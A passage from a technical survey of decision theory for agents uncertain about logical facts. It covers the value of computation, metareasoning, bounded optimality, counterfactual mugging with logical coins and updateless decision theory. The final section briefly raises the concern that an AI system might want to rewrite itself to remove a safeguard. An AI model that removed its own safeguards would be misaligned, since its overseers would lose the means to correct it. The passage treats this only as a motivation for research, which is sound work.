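The theory can also guide an agent that has to decide whether to run a test. Suppose the agent faces a long list of numbers near 2^40, half of them even, and running the test lowers its payoff by 1. Adding 10 to each payoff and dividing by 20 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. A right answer is then worth 1, a wrong one 0, passing 0.55, and testing before answering 0.95. One hypothesis recommends answering "composite" for even numbers, with a promise of 1, and running the test for odd numbers, with a promise of 0.95. These promises are always accurate, so the agent must eventually average at least 0.975. On the original scale this is 9.5, the value of checking the last digit before deciding whether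 to test.

The theory also covers cases where the unknown logical fact is the agent's own choice. In one case, the first option always gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because it gets 0 whenever it chooses the second.

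Oesterheld and colleagues considered calculating expected utilities from a logical inductor's credences instead. They report that this fails because the agent needs credences about what would happen if it took an option it does not take. Choosing at random occasionally would solve the problem, but they do not want rationality to require it.

### No guarantee for a single decision

All these results concern an endless series of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of choosing between a reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi. Their agent must eventually learn to treat such digits as even bets, but it need not do so "out-of-the-box". They say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on a famous conjecture.

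Learning can also take extremely long. With the allowance of 1/(*t* × *i*²), the tenth hypothesis needs about 6 × 10^25 rounds to accumulate enough allowance to outbid a rival that always bids 0.6. Replacing 1/*t* with 1/√*t* cuts this to about 900 rounds, but the agent may overestimate more in the early rounds. The definition permits both schedules and sets no deadline for learning. As with a logical inductor, one could replace the agent's first million choices with arbitrary ones, and it would still satisfy both conditions.

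The theory also scores each choice only by its immediate reward. This is adequate for a series of separate questions, but not for a plan whose benefits come later.

The theory also doesn't penalize the agent for the computing it does to make its choices. In the auction, the agent has to run every hypothesis that has received an allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't in general do this within the hypotheses' time limit. If it could, a hypothesis within the limit could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis and so would violate the coverage condition. If the hypotheses have enough time to test whether *n* is prime, the agent may therefore run the test inside the auction before it has decided whether the test is worth running.

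## Deciding whether one more step of computation is worth its cost

An agent can decide after each step whether to compute further, instead of choosing a whole program at the outset. This is the usual approach in metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. The agent compares choosing an action now with learning something first and then choosing. I. J. Good analysed that comparison in 1967 for the case where the evidence is free.

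### When free evidence can only help

Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose the evidence can turn out in several ways, *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all of them, so the most it can expect is

max over acts *a* of Σ Pr(*e*ₖ) × EU(*a* | *e*ₖ)

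where EU(*a* | *e*ₖ) is the expected utility of *a* once the agent has learned *e*ₖ. An agent that looks first can pick a separate act for each result, so it can expect

Σ Pr(*e*ₖ) × max over acts *a* of EU(*a* | *e*ₖ)

Whatever the computation's result, the best act given that result is at least as good as any act the agent could have fixed beforehand. If the agent runs the computation before choosing, the expected value of the act it chooses is therefore at least as high as if it chose now. Mathematically, the maximum of the expectations is at most the expectation of the maximum.

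Suppose the agent in the running example has a credence of 0.7 that *n* is composite, so answering "composite" has an expected utility of 4. A free partial check is equally likely to raise the credence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. At 0.9 the agent would answer "composite", with an expected utility of 8, and at 0.5 it would pass, with a utility of 1. Running the check therefore has an expected utility of 4.5. If the check could only move the credence to 0.8 or 0.6, the agent would answer "composite" either way, and its expected utility would still be 4.

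Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this before Good, in two unpublished manuscript pages from the 1920s, which covered evidence that shifts a credence without settling the question.

The proof doesn't require the states to be logically possible, so the evidence can be the result of a computation. The agent only needs a credence in each result the computation might return. For a logically omniscient agent, the two sums are always equal because it already knows the result.

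The theorem does need other assumptions, which Skyrms illustrates with cases where they fail:

- Getting the evidence must not change the states or the available acts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A computation breaks this assumption if the deadline passes while it runs, or if someone reacts to the agent's having run it, as the second party does in the deal over *n*.
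- The agent must be certain that it will revise its credences correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows has no reason to want the experiment. An agent with a faulty program for interpreting its own results is in a similar position.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as people usually state it, because it leaves out such presuppositions.

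When an agent only thinks, it may be hard to say what its evidence is. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that can change through thought alone. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for these credences if the agent trusts its later ones, much as a logical inductor comes to do. Under this condition, which he calls M, the agent's present credence in a statement, conditional on its later credence being 0.9, must also be 0.9, and likewise for every other value.

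An agent violates this condition if its credence that *n* is composite is 0.7 and it is certain that an hour's thought will raise that credence to 0.95. Someone who knows no more than the agent can exploit this by paying it 0.70 now for a bet that pays 1 if *n* is composite, then selling the bet back for 0.95 in an hour. They make 0.25 whether or not *n* is composite.

An agent needs a rule for when to stop thinking, even if thinking is free. Skyrms describes an agent that can always delay its decision to get more free information. If it always does, it never acts. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing, and this agent never chooses.

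### The value of a computation

Good distinguished type I rationality, which maximises expected utility while ignoring the cost of deliberation, from type II rationality, which includes that cost. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson first noted in 1968 that decision theory could also govern the choice of computations. Matheson borrowed the idea from the theory of the value of information. Good independently proposed it the same year for controlling a chess program's search.

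Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a general method in the late 1980s. Write V(*b*) for the expected utility of the best act given the credences *b*. In the simplest version of their definition, the value of a computation *C* that costs *c*, with the cost subtracted, is

VOC(*C*, *b*) = Σ Pr(*r* | *b*) × V(*b* after *r*) − V(*b*) − *c*

where the sum runs over the results *r* that *C* might return. The agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts as soon as no computation has a positive value. In the running example, a test that costs 3 therefore has a value of 9 − 3, or 6, at a credence of 0.5 and 1 − 3, or −2, at 0.95.

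This version treats *C* as the last computation before the agent acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates the full definition, in which the agent performs *C* and then continues optimally. The value of *C* therefore includes how much later computations improve the decision, minus their cost.

### Procedures that can stop at any time

The formula requires forecasts of results, and a medical example shows where an agent might get them. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure may lead to cardiac arrest, but ventilating her unnecessarily may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend ventilation if the probability of respiratory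 failure is above a threshold.

The program's medical model and the patient's symptoms determine this probability, but calculating it exactly may take too long because the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The probability is a logical fact that the program has not worked out, so the program represents its uncertainty by a distribution over the possible values. If it has to give advice immediately, it should use the mean of that distribution.

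Suppose the program's algorithm gradually narrows the distribution and can stop at any moment. To decide whether to continue for a time *t*, the program predicts what the distribution's mean might be by then, how likely each possible value is, and what it would recommend in each case. Horvitz and colleagues call the expected gain from continuing, minus the loss from the delay, the expected value of computation. The program should stop and give its advice once this value is negative for every *t*. It can base its forecasts on the algorithm's past performance on the same model and on proven limits on the algorithm's error.

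The harm from spending more time computing is also uncertain. Horvitz and colleagues assume that delay harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure. The expected harm from taking time to calculate the probability of respiratory failure therefore rises with that probability, and the threshold for treatment changes as time passes. An agent that assigned a fixed harm to each unit of delay would miss this connection, which the third of the five requirements is meant to cover.

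An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any point and still give an answer, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. If each second improves the answer less than the one before, the agent can stop once the next second's improvement isn't worth the extra computation. If the gains start small and grow later, this rule can make the agent stop too early.

### Computations as actions in their own decision process

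Hay and colleagues describe the whole sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, the model of repeated choice that Halpern, Rong and Saxena used for exploration. A state is the list of results the agent has obtained. In each state the agent can run another computation or stop. Running a computation costs *c* and adds a result to the list, with probability equal to the agent's current credence in that result. Stopping gives the agent the expected utility of its best act.

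The value W of a state is then the better of stopping and continuing:

W(*b*) = max { V(*b*), max over *C* of [ −*c* + Σ Pr(*r* | *b*) × W(*b* after *r*) ] }

The agent can solve this equation backwards, starting from the states where nothing remains to compute. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes a wide range of search algorithms in this form by defining the state as the full record of what the algorithm has done. If the agent has a fixed computation budget instead of a penalty for each step, the state also includes the remaining budget.

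Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the cost of each computation. In the running example, perfect information is worth 1 at a credence of 0.95, so if each step costs 0.1, the optimal policy takes at most ten steps on average.

The actual number of computation steps can be much higher than the expected number. Suppose an agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and it gives each of those two rates a credence of 0.5. It can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation slightly reduces its total utility. A success doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and a failure halves them, so one of each returns the agent to its original credences. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile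 again. An agent that keeps getting mixed results can therefore rationally lose more utility by simulating than the decision is worth, though with probability 1 it eventually stops.

The value of a computation also depends on the alternatives. In another of their examples, action 1 has a utility of −1.5 or 1.5 and action 2 has a utility of 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. The agent can find out either action's utility, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its total. If there is also a safe action with a utility of 0, the agent should investigate action 1 first, because its expected utility is then 1.05, compared with 1.01 if it starts with action 2. If the safe action has a utility of 1, the agent should start with action 2, for an expected 1.20 instead of 1.14. An agent therefore can't give each computation a fixed score and run the one that scores highest.

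### Where looking one step ahead fails

Solving the full equation is often impractical, so agents commonly use the simple formula to look only one computation ahead. Suppose the question is the parity of two distant binary digits of pi, that is, whether they are the same or different. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, and computing each bit costs 2. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in each value of each bit and treats the bits as independent.

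If the agent computes nothing, it gives each answer a credence of 0.5, so it passes and gets 1. If it computes one bit, the other is still unknown and the credences stay at 0.5, so it passes again and ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. The one-step value of computing either bit is therefore −2, and an agent that looks only one step ahead passes without computing anything. But if it computed both bits, it would be sure of the answer and end up with 10 − 4 = 6.

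The full equation gives the right result. Once the agent knows one bit, the better choice is to compute the other, so that state is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Computing a first bit is then worth 8 − 2 = 6, better than passing for 1. Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. With four bits, computing them all yields 2, still better than passing, but an agent that looked only three steps ahead would pass.

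The same thing happens with trial division on a number drawn at random from 170 to 288, when each division costs 1. The table gives the agent's prospects after each division that finds no factor, excluding the cost of divisions already done.

| Primes tried without success | Answer now | One more division, then answer | Continue until certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.30 | 5.30 | 7.49 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 3.24 | 6.95 |
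| 2, 3 | 1.28 | 4.38 | 6.90 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 4.19 | 5.77 | 7.35 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 6.30 | 7.52 | 8.11 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 8.33 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

Dividing by 2 can't change the agent's answer, because "composite" remains the best answer even if the number is odd. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore answers immediately and gives up 1.19. If it had made the first division for some other reason, it would have continued to the end. The agent has to look three divisions ahead to find a plan that is better than answering immediately, because the best plan it can find by looking two ahead is worth 5.65.

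Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop in the present state and in every state that further computing could lead to. In the parity example, an agent following the rule would compute if it already knew one bit, so this second result does not guarantee that stopping is optimal.

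Despite this weakness, the rule has worked in practice. Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but they still used it to build an Othello program. The program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. In a game tree, a single step often reveals that another move is better.

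The agent can also treat several computations as one. Computing both bits as a single computation that costs 4 has a one-step value of 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. However, 20 available computations can form about a million bundles, so the agent needs a way to choose which to consider.

Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that looks any number of steps ahead, but only at computations about one action at a time. In simulated choices among 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the other methods they tried, including the one-step rule, which soon reached positions where no single simulation could change the choice. But the blinkered policy requires the payoffs of different actions to be independent. It does not apply to the running example, because "prime" is right exactly when "composite" is wrong.

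For the board game Go, Hay and colleagues instead estimated an upper limit on the value of running a further batch of simulations. Their program stopped simulating when the estimate was too low and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against UCT, the standard method for allocating simulations at the time. UCT comes from the theory of slot machines, where every trial has a real payoff. It therefore avoids trying moves that look bad, although simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

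### Deciding how much to think about thinking

Choosing computations well also takes computation, which the formulas above leave out. Hay and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the agent chooses between one option of known value and one it can simulate, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The optimal policy runs at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the cost of each, but finding this policy takes time proportional to 1/*c*². If each simulation costs 0.001, the agent runs at most 247 simulations, while finding the policy takes on the order of a million steps. This is reasonable if a simulation takes hours or the decision is critical, but if a simulation takes a microsecond, the agent would do better to run 247 of them without finding the optimal policy first.

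Deciding whether the policy is worth finding also takes thought, and so does deciding whether that thought is worthwhile. This regress is behind Savage's worry about paradox. In daily life people stop after a level or two. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, sees the problem as explaining what would make stopping there rational.

Lipman (1991) gives a mathematical answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and an amount that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent could also try to compute the amount, so the modeller adds every procedure for computing it to the list of options. The agent may not know how hard these procedures are, so the modeller adds states to represent that uncertainty. The agent may have ways to resolve that uncertainty too, such as buying a book of algorithms,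 and the modeller must add these to the list.

Lipman proves that if the modeller continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, it always reaches a point where the states cover all the agent's uncertainty about its options, and the options include every way of resolving that uncertainty. The finite levels alone are not enough in general, because a procedure that investigates something at level 0, then something at level 1, and so on, does not belong to any of them. For the proof, Lipman has to limit how many levels a single computation can draw on. Otherwise there would be a separate computation for every set of states, and the states could not describe them all.

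At that point no higher level is left to consider, so we can assume that the agent simply chooses the option it perceives as best. Only the modeller goes through the infinite sequence. Lipman concludes that we can consistently say that an agent has limited rationality and that it chooses its decision procedure optimally.

This defends a way of modelling agents, but it gives an agent little guidance. The proof shows that suitable options and states exist without showing how to construct them. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, however inaccurate they are. If an agent's first impression is that testing *n* is pointless, it answers without testing. In the model, that choice is optimal, even if the test takes almost no computation and would have added 9. Lipman leaves open how an agent should form its first impressions. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty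 about itself, so some uncertainty always remains.

An agent can sometimes end the regress by recognizing that thinking at any level can't add more value than a free, perfect answer would. In the running example, this limit is 1 at a credence of 0.95, so an agent can answer immediately if it knows that any useful thought would cost more than 1. At a credence of 0.5, the limit is 9, which allows a lot of thinking about thinking, so the agent needs another reason to stop.

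### Letting a designer settle the matter

The alternative is Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, in which a designer does the metareasoning beforehand. The designer chooses from programs that the hardware can run, so the agent can always meet this standard. There may be no program that achieves Type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian interpret it, because it requires finding the best deliberation for each decision in the time available.

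A designer who knows that the agent will face two-bit parity questions can work through the equation once and write a program that computes both bits. If the costs vary, the program can compute both bits whenever their total cost is below 9, a check that takes one addition and one comparison. The agent then avoids the mistake of looking only one step ahead without doing any metareasoning. Horvitz and colleagues likewise suggest preparing control strategies offline when evaluating computations in real time would take too long.

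How well the chosen program performs depends on how well the designer knows the questions it will face. For numbers from 170 to 288, the best program answers "prime" if no prime up to 13 divides the number. Suppose the agent uses this program on numbers near 2^40. About 19% of them have no factor up to 13, and only about 19% of those are prime, so most of its "prime" answers are wrong. It averages about 4.3 after deductions for its divisions, whereas always answering "composite" without computing anything would average 9.28.

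Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which generalises the way computer scientists compare algorithms on large problems. They construct programs that meet this standard under any time pressure, so the designer needs to know what kinds of problem the agent will face but not the deadlines.

Developers can also use training to settle this question in advance, as in recent work on language models. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes needlessly long reasoning by these models as a failure of metareasoning, since more computation is worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a model a series of problems and strictly limit the total text it can generate. They first train it to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether the problem is worth attempting, then use reinforcement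 learning to teach it to divide the budget across the series. Under tight budgets in mathematics, it scored up to 417% higher than the best alternative built on the same model, though an increase that large is possible only if the alternative scored less than a fifth of the maximum. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) instead has an agent reason explicitly about what to compute next while it works. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, this agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets.

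## Committing to a plan before the results of computation are known

A designer who writes an agent's program in advance decides both what the agent will compute and what it will do with the results. In the deal over *n*, for example, the agent is offered 10 if *n* is composite, but only if it will still pay 4 after a test shows that *n* is prime. It therefore has a reason to commit to paying before it computes.

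### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

The best-known problem of this kind is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A predictor that can reliably predict how the agent would behave tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the toss with a logical coin, the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that has not computed the digit assigns each case a probability of 0.5, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy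 of refusing.

The predictor then announces that the digit is 8, and the agent confirms this. Paying now just loses $100. The digit is even in every coherent world, so the policy of paying could never have earned $10,000.

An agent that can already compute the digit when it chooses its policy has no reason to pay. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) calls this agent "smart" and contrasts it with a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit and should agree to pay. The hard case is an agent that starts out stupid and becomes smart before the predictor asks for the money.

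### What the predictor simulates

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, at first saw no conflict between computing the digit and collecting the reward. Suppose the agent computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is odd, a predictor that runs the agent's program will see it pay, so the agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. This policy has an expected value of $5,000 before the digit is known, which is $50 more than always paying.

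Nesov replied that the predictor runs an altered version of the agent's program. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, it replaces the part that works out the parity with the answer "even" and runs the rest. The altered program refuses to pay, so the agent gets nothing. In Nesov's view, we do the same thing when we ask what someone would do if a coin had landed the other way, because we replace the agent's knowledge of the coin and leave everything else alone.

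Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if an odd digit of pi were even. The answer depends on how the predictor edits the program, and an agent that knew the editing method would rewrite itself to get a favourable result. Dai also asked what the predictor would do if the logical coin were the parity of 0. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. A single procedure supplies everything the agent knows about a remote digit, so one can trace the digit's influence, whereas the parity of small numbers affects almost all of the agent's reasoning. Even for a remote digit, it is unclear what the predictor should edit if the agent computes the digit by two methods and compares the results.

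The problem is well defined if the predictor asks what the agent would do if told that the digit is even, because the predictor can then run the unaltered program on that input. It is also well defined if the predictor acts before anyone has computed the digit and relies on its credence that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even. The deal over *n* can work this way. The second party needs only a reasonable expectation about the agent's behaviour and doesn't have to simulate false arithmetic.

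Dai later suggested that an agent whose calculation returns "even" might be the edited copy inside the predictor's simulation. The real agent gets this result if the digit is even, and the copy gets it if the digit is odd. The agent therefore stays uncertain about the digit and should pay, without giving any weight to a world where arithmetic fails. This solution is attractive, but it requires a predictor that runs such copies. If the other party judges the agent by its reputation instead, the agent has no reason to doubt its own calculation.

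### Whether to keep caring about impossible worlds

If the agent trusts its calculation and still pays, it seems to be acting for the benefit of a world that it knows to be contradictory. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a writer using the name cousin_it asks whether an agent should really accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. The post then argues that refusing has a price too:

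1. An agent has to write a program that will face counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. The agent can't compute the coin, but the program will be able to, and the agent will receive whatever the program earns.
2. The only thing the agent has to decide is whether the program pays.
3. Deciding that it pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

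Any agent that bets on unknown digits will therefore write a program that pays, even though the digit's parity will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. If the agent itself would refuse to pay in the program's place, it would want to replace itself with something that would pay. To avoid this, it would have to keep a fixed set of early credences about mathematics and always act on them.

One reply is that learning a logical fact differs from learning how a coin landed. An updateless agent that sees the coin learns where it is among the worlds it considered from the start, so it can keep judging its policy by the results across all of them. A calculation changes which worlds belong in the collection, so the agent has two valuations of the same policy, one from before the calculation and one from after. The reply doesn't settle how to balance them, but it leans towards refusing to pay.

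The argument about the program is convincing as advice to someone who does not yet know the digit, but weaker as advice to an agent that already knows it and never committed itself beforehand. A comment below the post makes much the same distinction between what kind of AI one should write and what decision theory one should follow. Fixed logical credences are a plausible answer to the first question, but they do not obviously answer the second.

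### Why plans about reasoning are harder than plans about coins

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes a problem in which an agent does badly by simply acting on its latest credences. The agent can take 5 or 10. It learns a bit *b* before a predictor that is otherwise far more powerful can learn it. If *b* is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when *b* is 0.

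The best policy is to take the 5 when *b* is 0 and the 10 when *b* is 1. If each value has a probability of 0.5, this policy is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = 57.5. But an agent that has learned that *b* is 0 can't get the reward, so it takes the 10. An agent that has learned that *b* is 1 can't change what it would have done if *b* were 0, so it also takes the 10. The predictor foresees both choices, so the agent averages 10.

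Garrabrant points out that people face this problem whenever they keep secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, because if they always answered when they had no secret, refusing would reveal that they had one. Poker players likewise play some weak hands as if they were strong.

An ordinary updateless agent solves the problem by using the credences it had before it learned *b* to choose a table with one action for each value of *b*. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early credences are the prices of a market that has only just begun trading, and its later credences are not simply those early ones updated on what it has since proved.

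In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant attributes the difficulty of planning before computing to a difference in ability between the agent's earlier and later selves. In the simple models where updatelessness works, the agent is logically omniscient from the start and learns only from observations. It can therefore choose a complete table of responses to those observations, which its later selves follow without thinking. If the agent also learns logic, its later selves reason better than the self that made the plan. The planner can't foresee all their conclusions, so it has to choose a program for them to run without fully understanding what that program will do.

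The planner is then like a person who hires a much cleverer assistant and wants to keep control. Garrabrant regards this as one case of the general problem of how a limited agent can direct a more powerful one. The instructions must be simple enough for the early agent to understand, but they must also control the later agent, which has to use all its ability to carry them out.

### Thinking briefly and then fixing a policy

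Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses the resulting credences to choose a policy, and then runs the inductor for longer. The policy is a program that takes the later credences as input and returns an action. The agent therefore benefits from the longer computation, but it decides how to use the results before it has them.

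In the running example, suppose the agent's credence that *n* is composite is 0.5 and that the test costs 3. Its early self can choose the policy "run the test, give the right answer, and pay the 4 if *n* is prime". It then expects 7 from the answer, after the cost of the test, and another 3 from the deal. An agent that used the test result for both decisions would refuse to pay, lose the deal and expect only 7.

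An agent using policy selection pays in counterfactual mugging as long as the digit is too hard to compute in the short first run. If the digit is easier, the agent learns it before choosing a policy and refuses to pay. Shortening the first run makes the agent pay for some easier digits too, but it then chooses its policy with poorer credences. Demski considers this a real trade-off and admits that the method gives no guidance on when to stop the first run.

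Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) raises the same problem for a coin that depends on whether a large number is prime. An agent can apply many partial tests before deciding whether to accept the gamble, and nothing determines how many it should use. The table shows how much this matters when the agent uses trial division on a number drawn at random from 170 to 288. It gives the value of promising to pay 4 if the number is prime, in return for 10 if it is composite, after a series of divisions that find no factor.

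| Primes tried without success | Credence in "composite" | Worth of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.82 | 7.41 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 4.78 |
| 2, 3 | 0.44 | 2.10 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0.19 | −1.41 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 0.08 | −2.83 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 0 | −4 |

An agent that fixes its policy after three failed divisions will pay, while an agent that does a fourth before fixing its policy will not, and each chooses correctly given its own credences.

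Stopping too early is also dangerous. A logical inductor's first credences can be almost arbitrary, so a policy that looks best by those credences may be terrible. Demski acknowledges that the agent is locked into the policy it chooses. Following that policy might lead the agent to find better ones later and imitate them, but nothing guarantees this, and the agent can't keep thinking about which policy to follow.

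Richard Ngo suggested adding levels, so that a very short run determines how to use a short run, which determines how to use a long one. Soto, who later worked with Demski on the problem, replied that each extra level protects the agent from learning too much but gives more control to a version of it that knows even less. He thought the problem has no general solution, because stopping "too early" or "too late" just means having learned too little or too much, and that one can only look for stopping points that work well in the situations one expects.

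The case for committing early depends less on the early credences in some problems than in others. Suppose a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a small sum in an open one. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. If it does this before choosing a plan, it will take both boxes whatever it finds, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the closed box empty. An agent that commits beforehand to taking only the closed box ends up richer itself. Demski calls such cases "all-upside". In counterfactual mugging, which is "mixed-upside", the agent that pays gets nothing. The gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes exists, so the case for paying depends entirely on the early credences.

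A reply to Demski points out that the agent also has to know that its logical coin is hard. In the reply's example, the agent can find short proofs, the predictor can find medium ones, and the coin's value takes a long proof. The predictor gives the reward if it can prove "if the coin is true, the agent pays". If there were a medium proof that the coin is false, the predictor could prove this conditional for every agent, since a false condition implies anything, and would reward even agents that refuse. The agent can't rule this out with short proofs, so it still pays, but only because it fails to discover what would happen if it refused. Demski answers that experience or the assumptions of cryptography could make a logical inductor confident that a coin is hard. That seems right for familiar problems such as factoring, though the agent has to acquire the experience before it fixes its policy.

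### Why a plan cannot cover every result of thought

*UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts by Diffractor, attempts to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it can't or didn't. What the agent sees in its environment is usually plannable, while the numbers it computes as it decides, such as the expected utility of a policy, are usually unplanned. These numbers influence its choice as much as anything it sees, but a standard table of responses doesn't include them.

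Tables are large even without such rows. Ten yes-or-no observations can turn out in 1,024 ways. If the response in each case can affect what happens in every other case, as in counterfactual mugging, the agent needs about a million numbers to describe those effects. With 20 observations, there are about a million cases and a trillion effects.

Adding the results of the agent's own computations makes the table far larger. Ten credences, each rounded to a hundredth, can take about 10^20 combinations of values, and the agent would need a response to each. To choose those responses well, it would have to estimate what each would achieve, and these estimates would be new observations for which it had no planned response. Diffractor concludes from this that no agent can plan a response to everything.

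An agent can make do with less detail. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post, suggests making policies about only a small number of key beliefs. For the deal over *n*, a single belief about whether *n* is prime would be enough. Diffractor instead has the early self estimate how much each later response adds to its overall expected utility, without tracking where the benefit arises. Similarly, people often know that keeping confidences serves them well without being able to list the occasions. With ten observations, Diffractor's method takes a few thousand numbers instead of a million, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of observations.

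### The case for putting a decision off

An agent that can't plan everything in advance might prefer to leave its decisions to its later, better-informed self. Diffractor sketches an argument that a logical inductor will come to favour this, adapting Good's argument by replacing evidence with thought. The highest of the agent's later estimates is at least as high as its later estimate for any particular act *A*. Since a logical inductor comes to trust its later credences, in the limit it expects its later estimate for *A* to equal its present one. It therefore expects thinking longer to do at least as well as choosing *A* now.

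The argument also requires that committing to *A* now be worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign to *A* later if it waits. This assumption is needed because the present estimate is for committing to *A* now, while the later estimate is for doing *A* after a delay.

Diffractor calls this the most critical and dubious assumption in the argument. It fails against a fairly simple opponent that can see any commitment the agent makes now but can't work out what the agent will do later. It also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable way.

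The second party in the deal over *n* can be an opponent of the first kind. Suppose the agent's credence that *n* is composite is 0.5. If the offer stood whether or not the agent promised to pay, the agent could wait for the result, collect 10 if *n* was composite and refuse to pay if it was prime. Waiting would be worth 5, while promising would be worth 3. But if the second party pays only agents that have visibly promised, waiting is worth 0 and the agent should make the promise now.

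UDT1.01 is a rule for combining the two considerations. It separates an act's effects on later events from its effects on earlier events and on situations that would have arisen if things had gone differently. It then adds a correction for cases where an early commitment can achieve something that a later decision cannot. The agent uses its current credences for effects on later events, and the last credences it held before learning which way things would go for the situations that would have arisen otherwise.

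In the deal over *n*, an agent that has just proved *n* prime would therefore go back to its credence of 0.5. At that credence, paying has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent pays. If it has also learned that handing over the money would lower its utility by 40, the expected loss becomes 20 and it refuses. This rule gives promises weight without making them absolute, which protects the agent from some of its earlier mistakes.

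Diffractor shows that, for any plannable observation and any way of responding to it, mixing in a little of UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in a little of any alternative. The proof needs assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong". The result also covers only small changes, and a policy that no small change can improve may still be far from the best.

The rule also needs credences about how acts in one situation affect others. A logical inductor would be the natural source of these, but Diffractor could not use one directly. The series includes a method for getting an inductor to assign implicit credences to exponentially many possibilities, which Diffractor considers a critical step but not enough. UDT1.01 therefore still lacks a source for the credences it needs, though it covers stable plans more fully than the other proposals do.

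### Agents that do not want to rewrite themselves

An agent with stable plans should not want to replace itself with an agent that decides differently. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which this holds. One motivation is that a safeguard in an AI system is of little use if the system will want to remove it. In the paper's models, a policy assigns an action to each observation, and some actions are self-modifications that force the agent to respond to another observation in a particular way. The agent judges everything by the credences it had before any observation.

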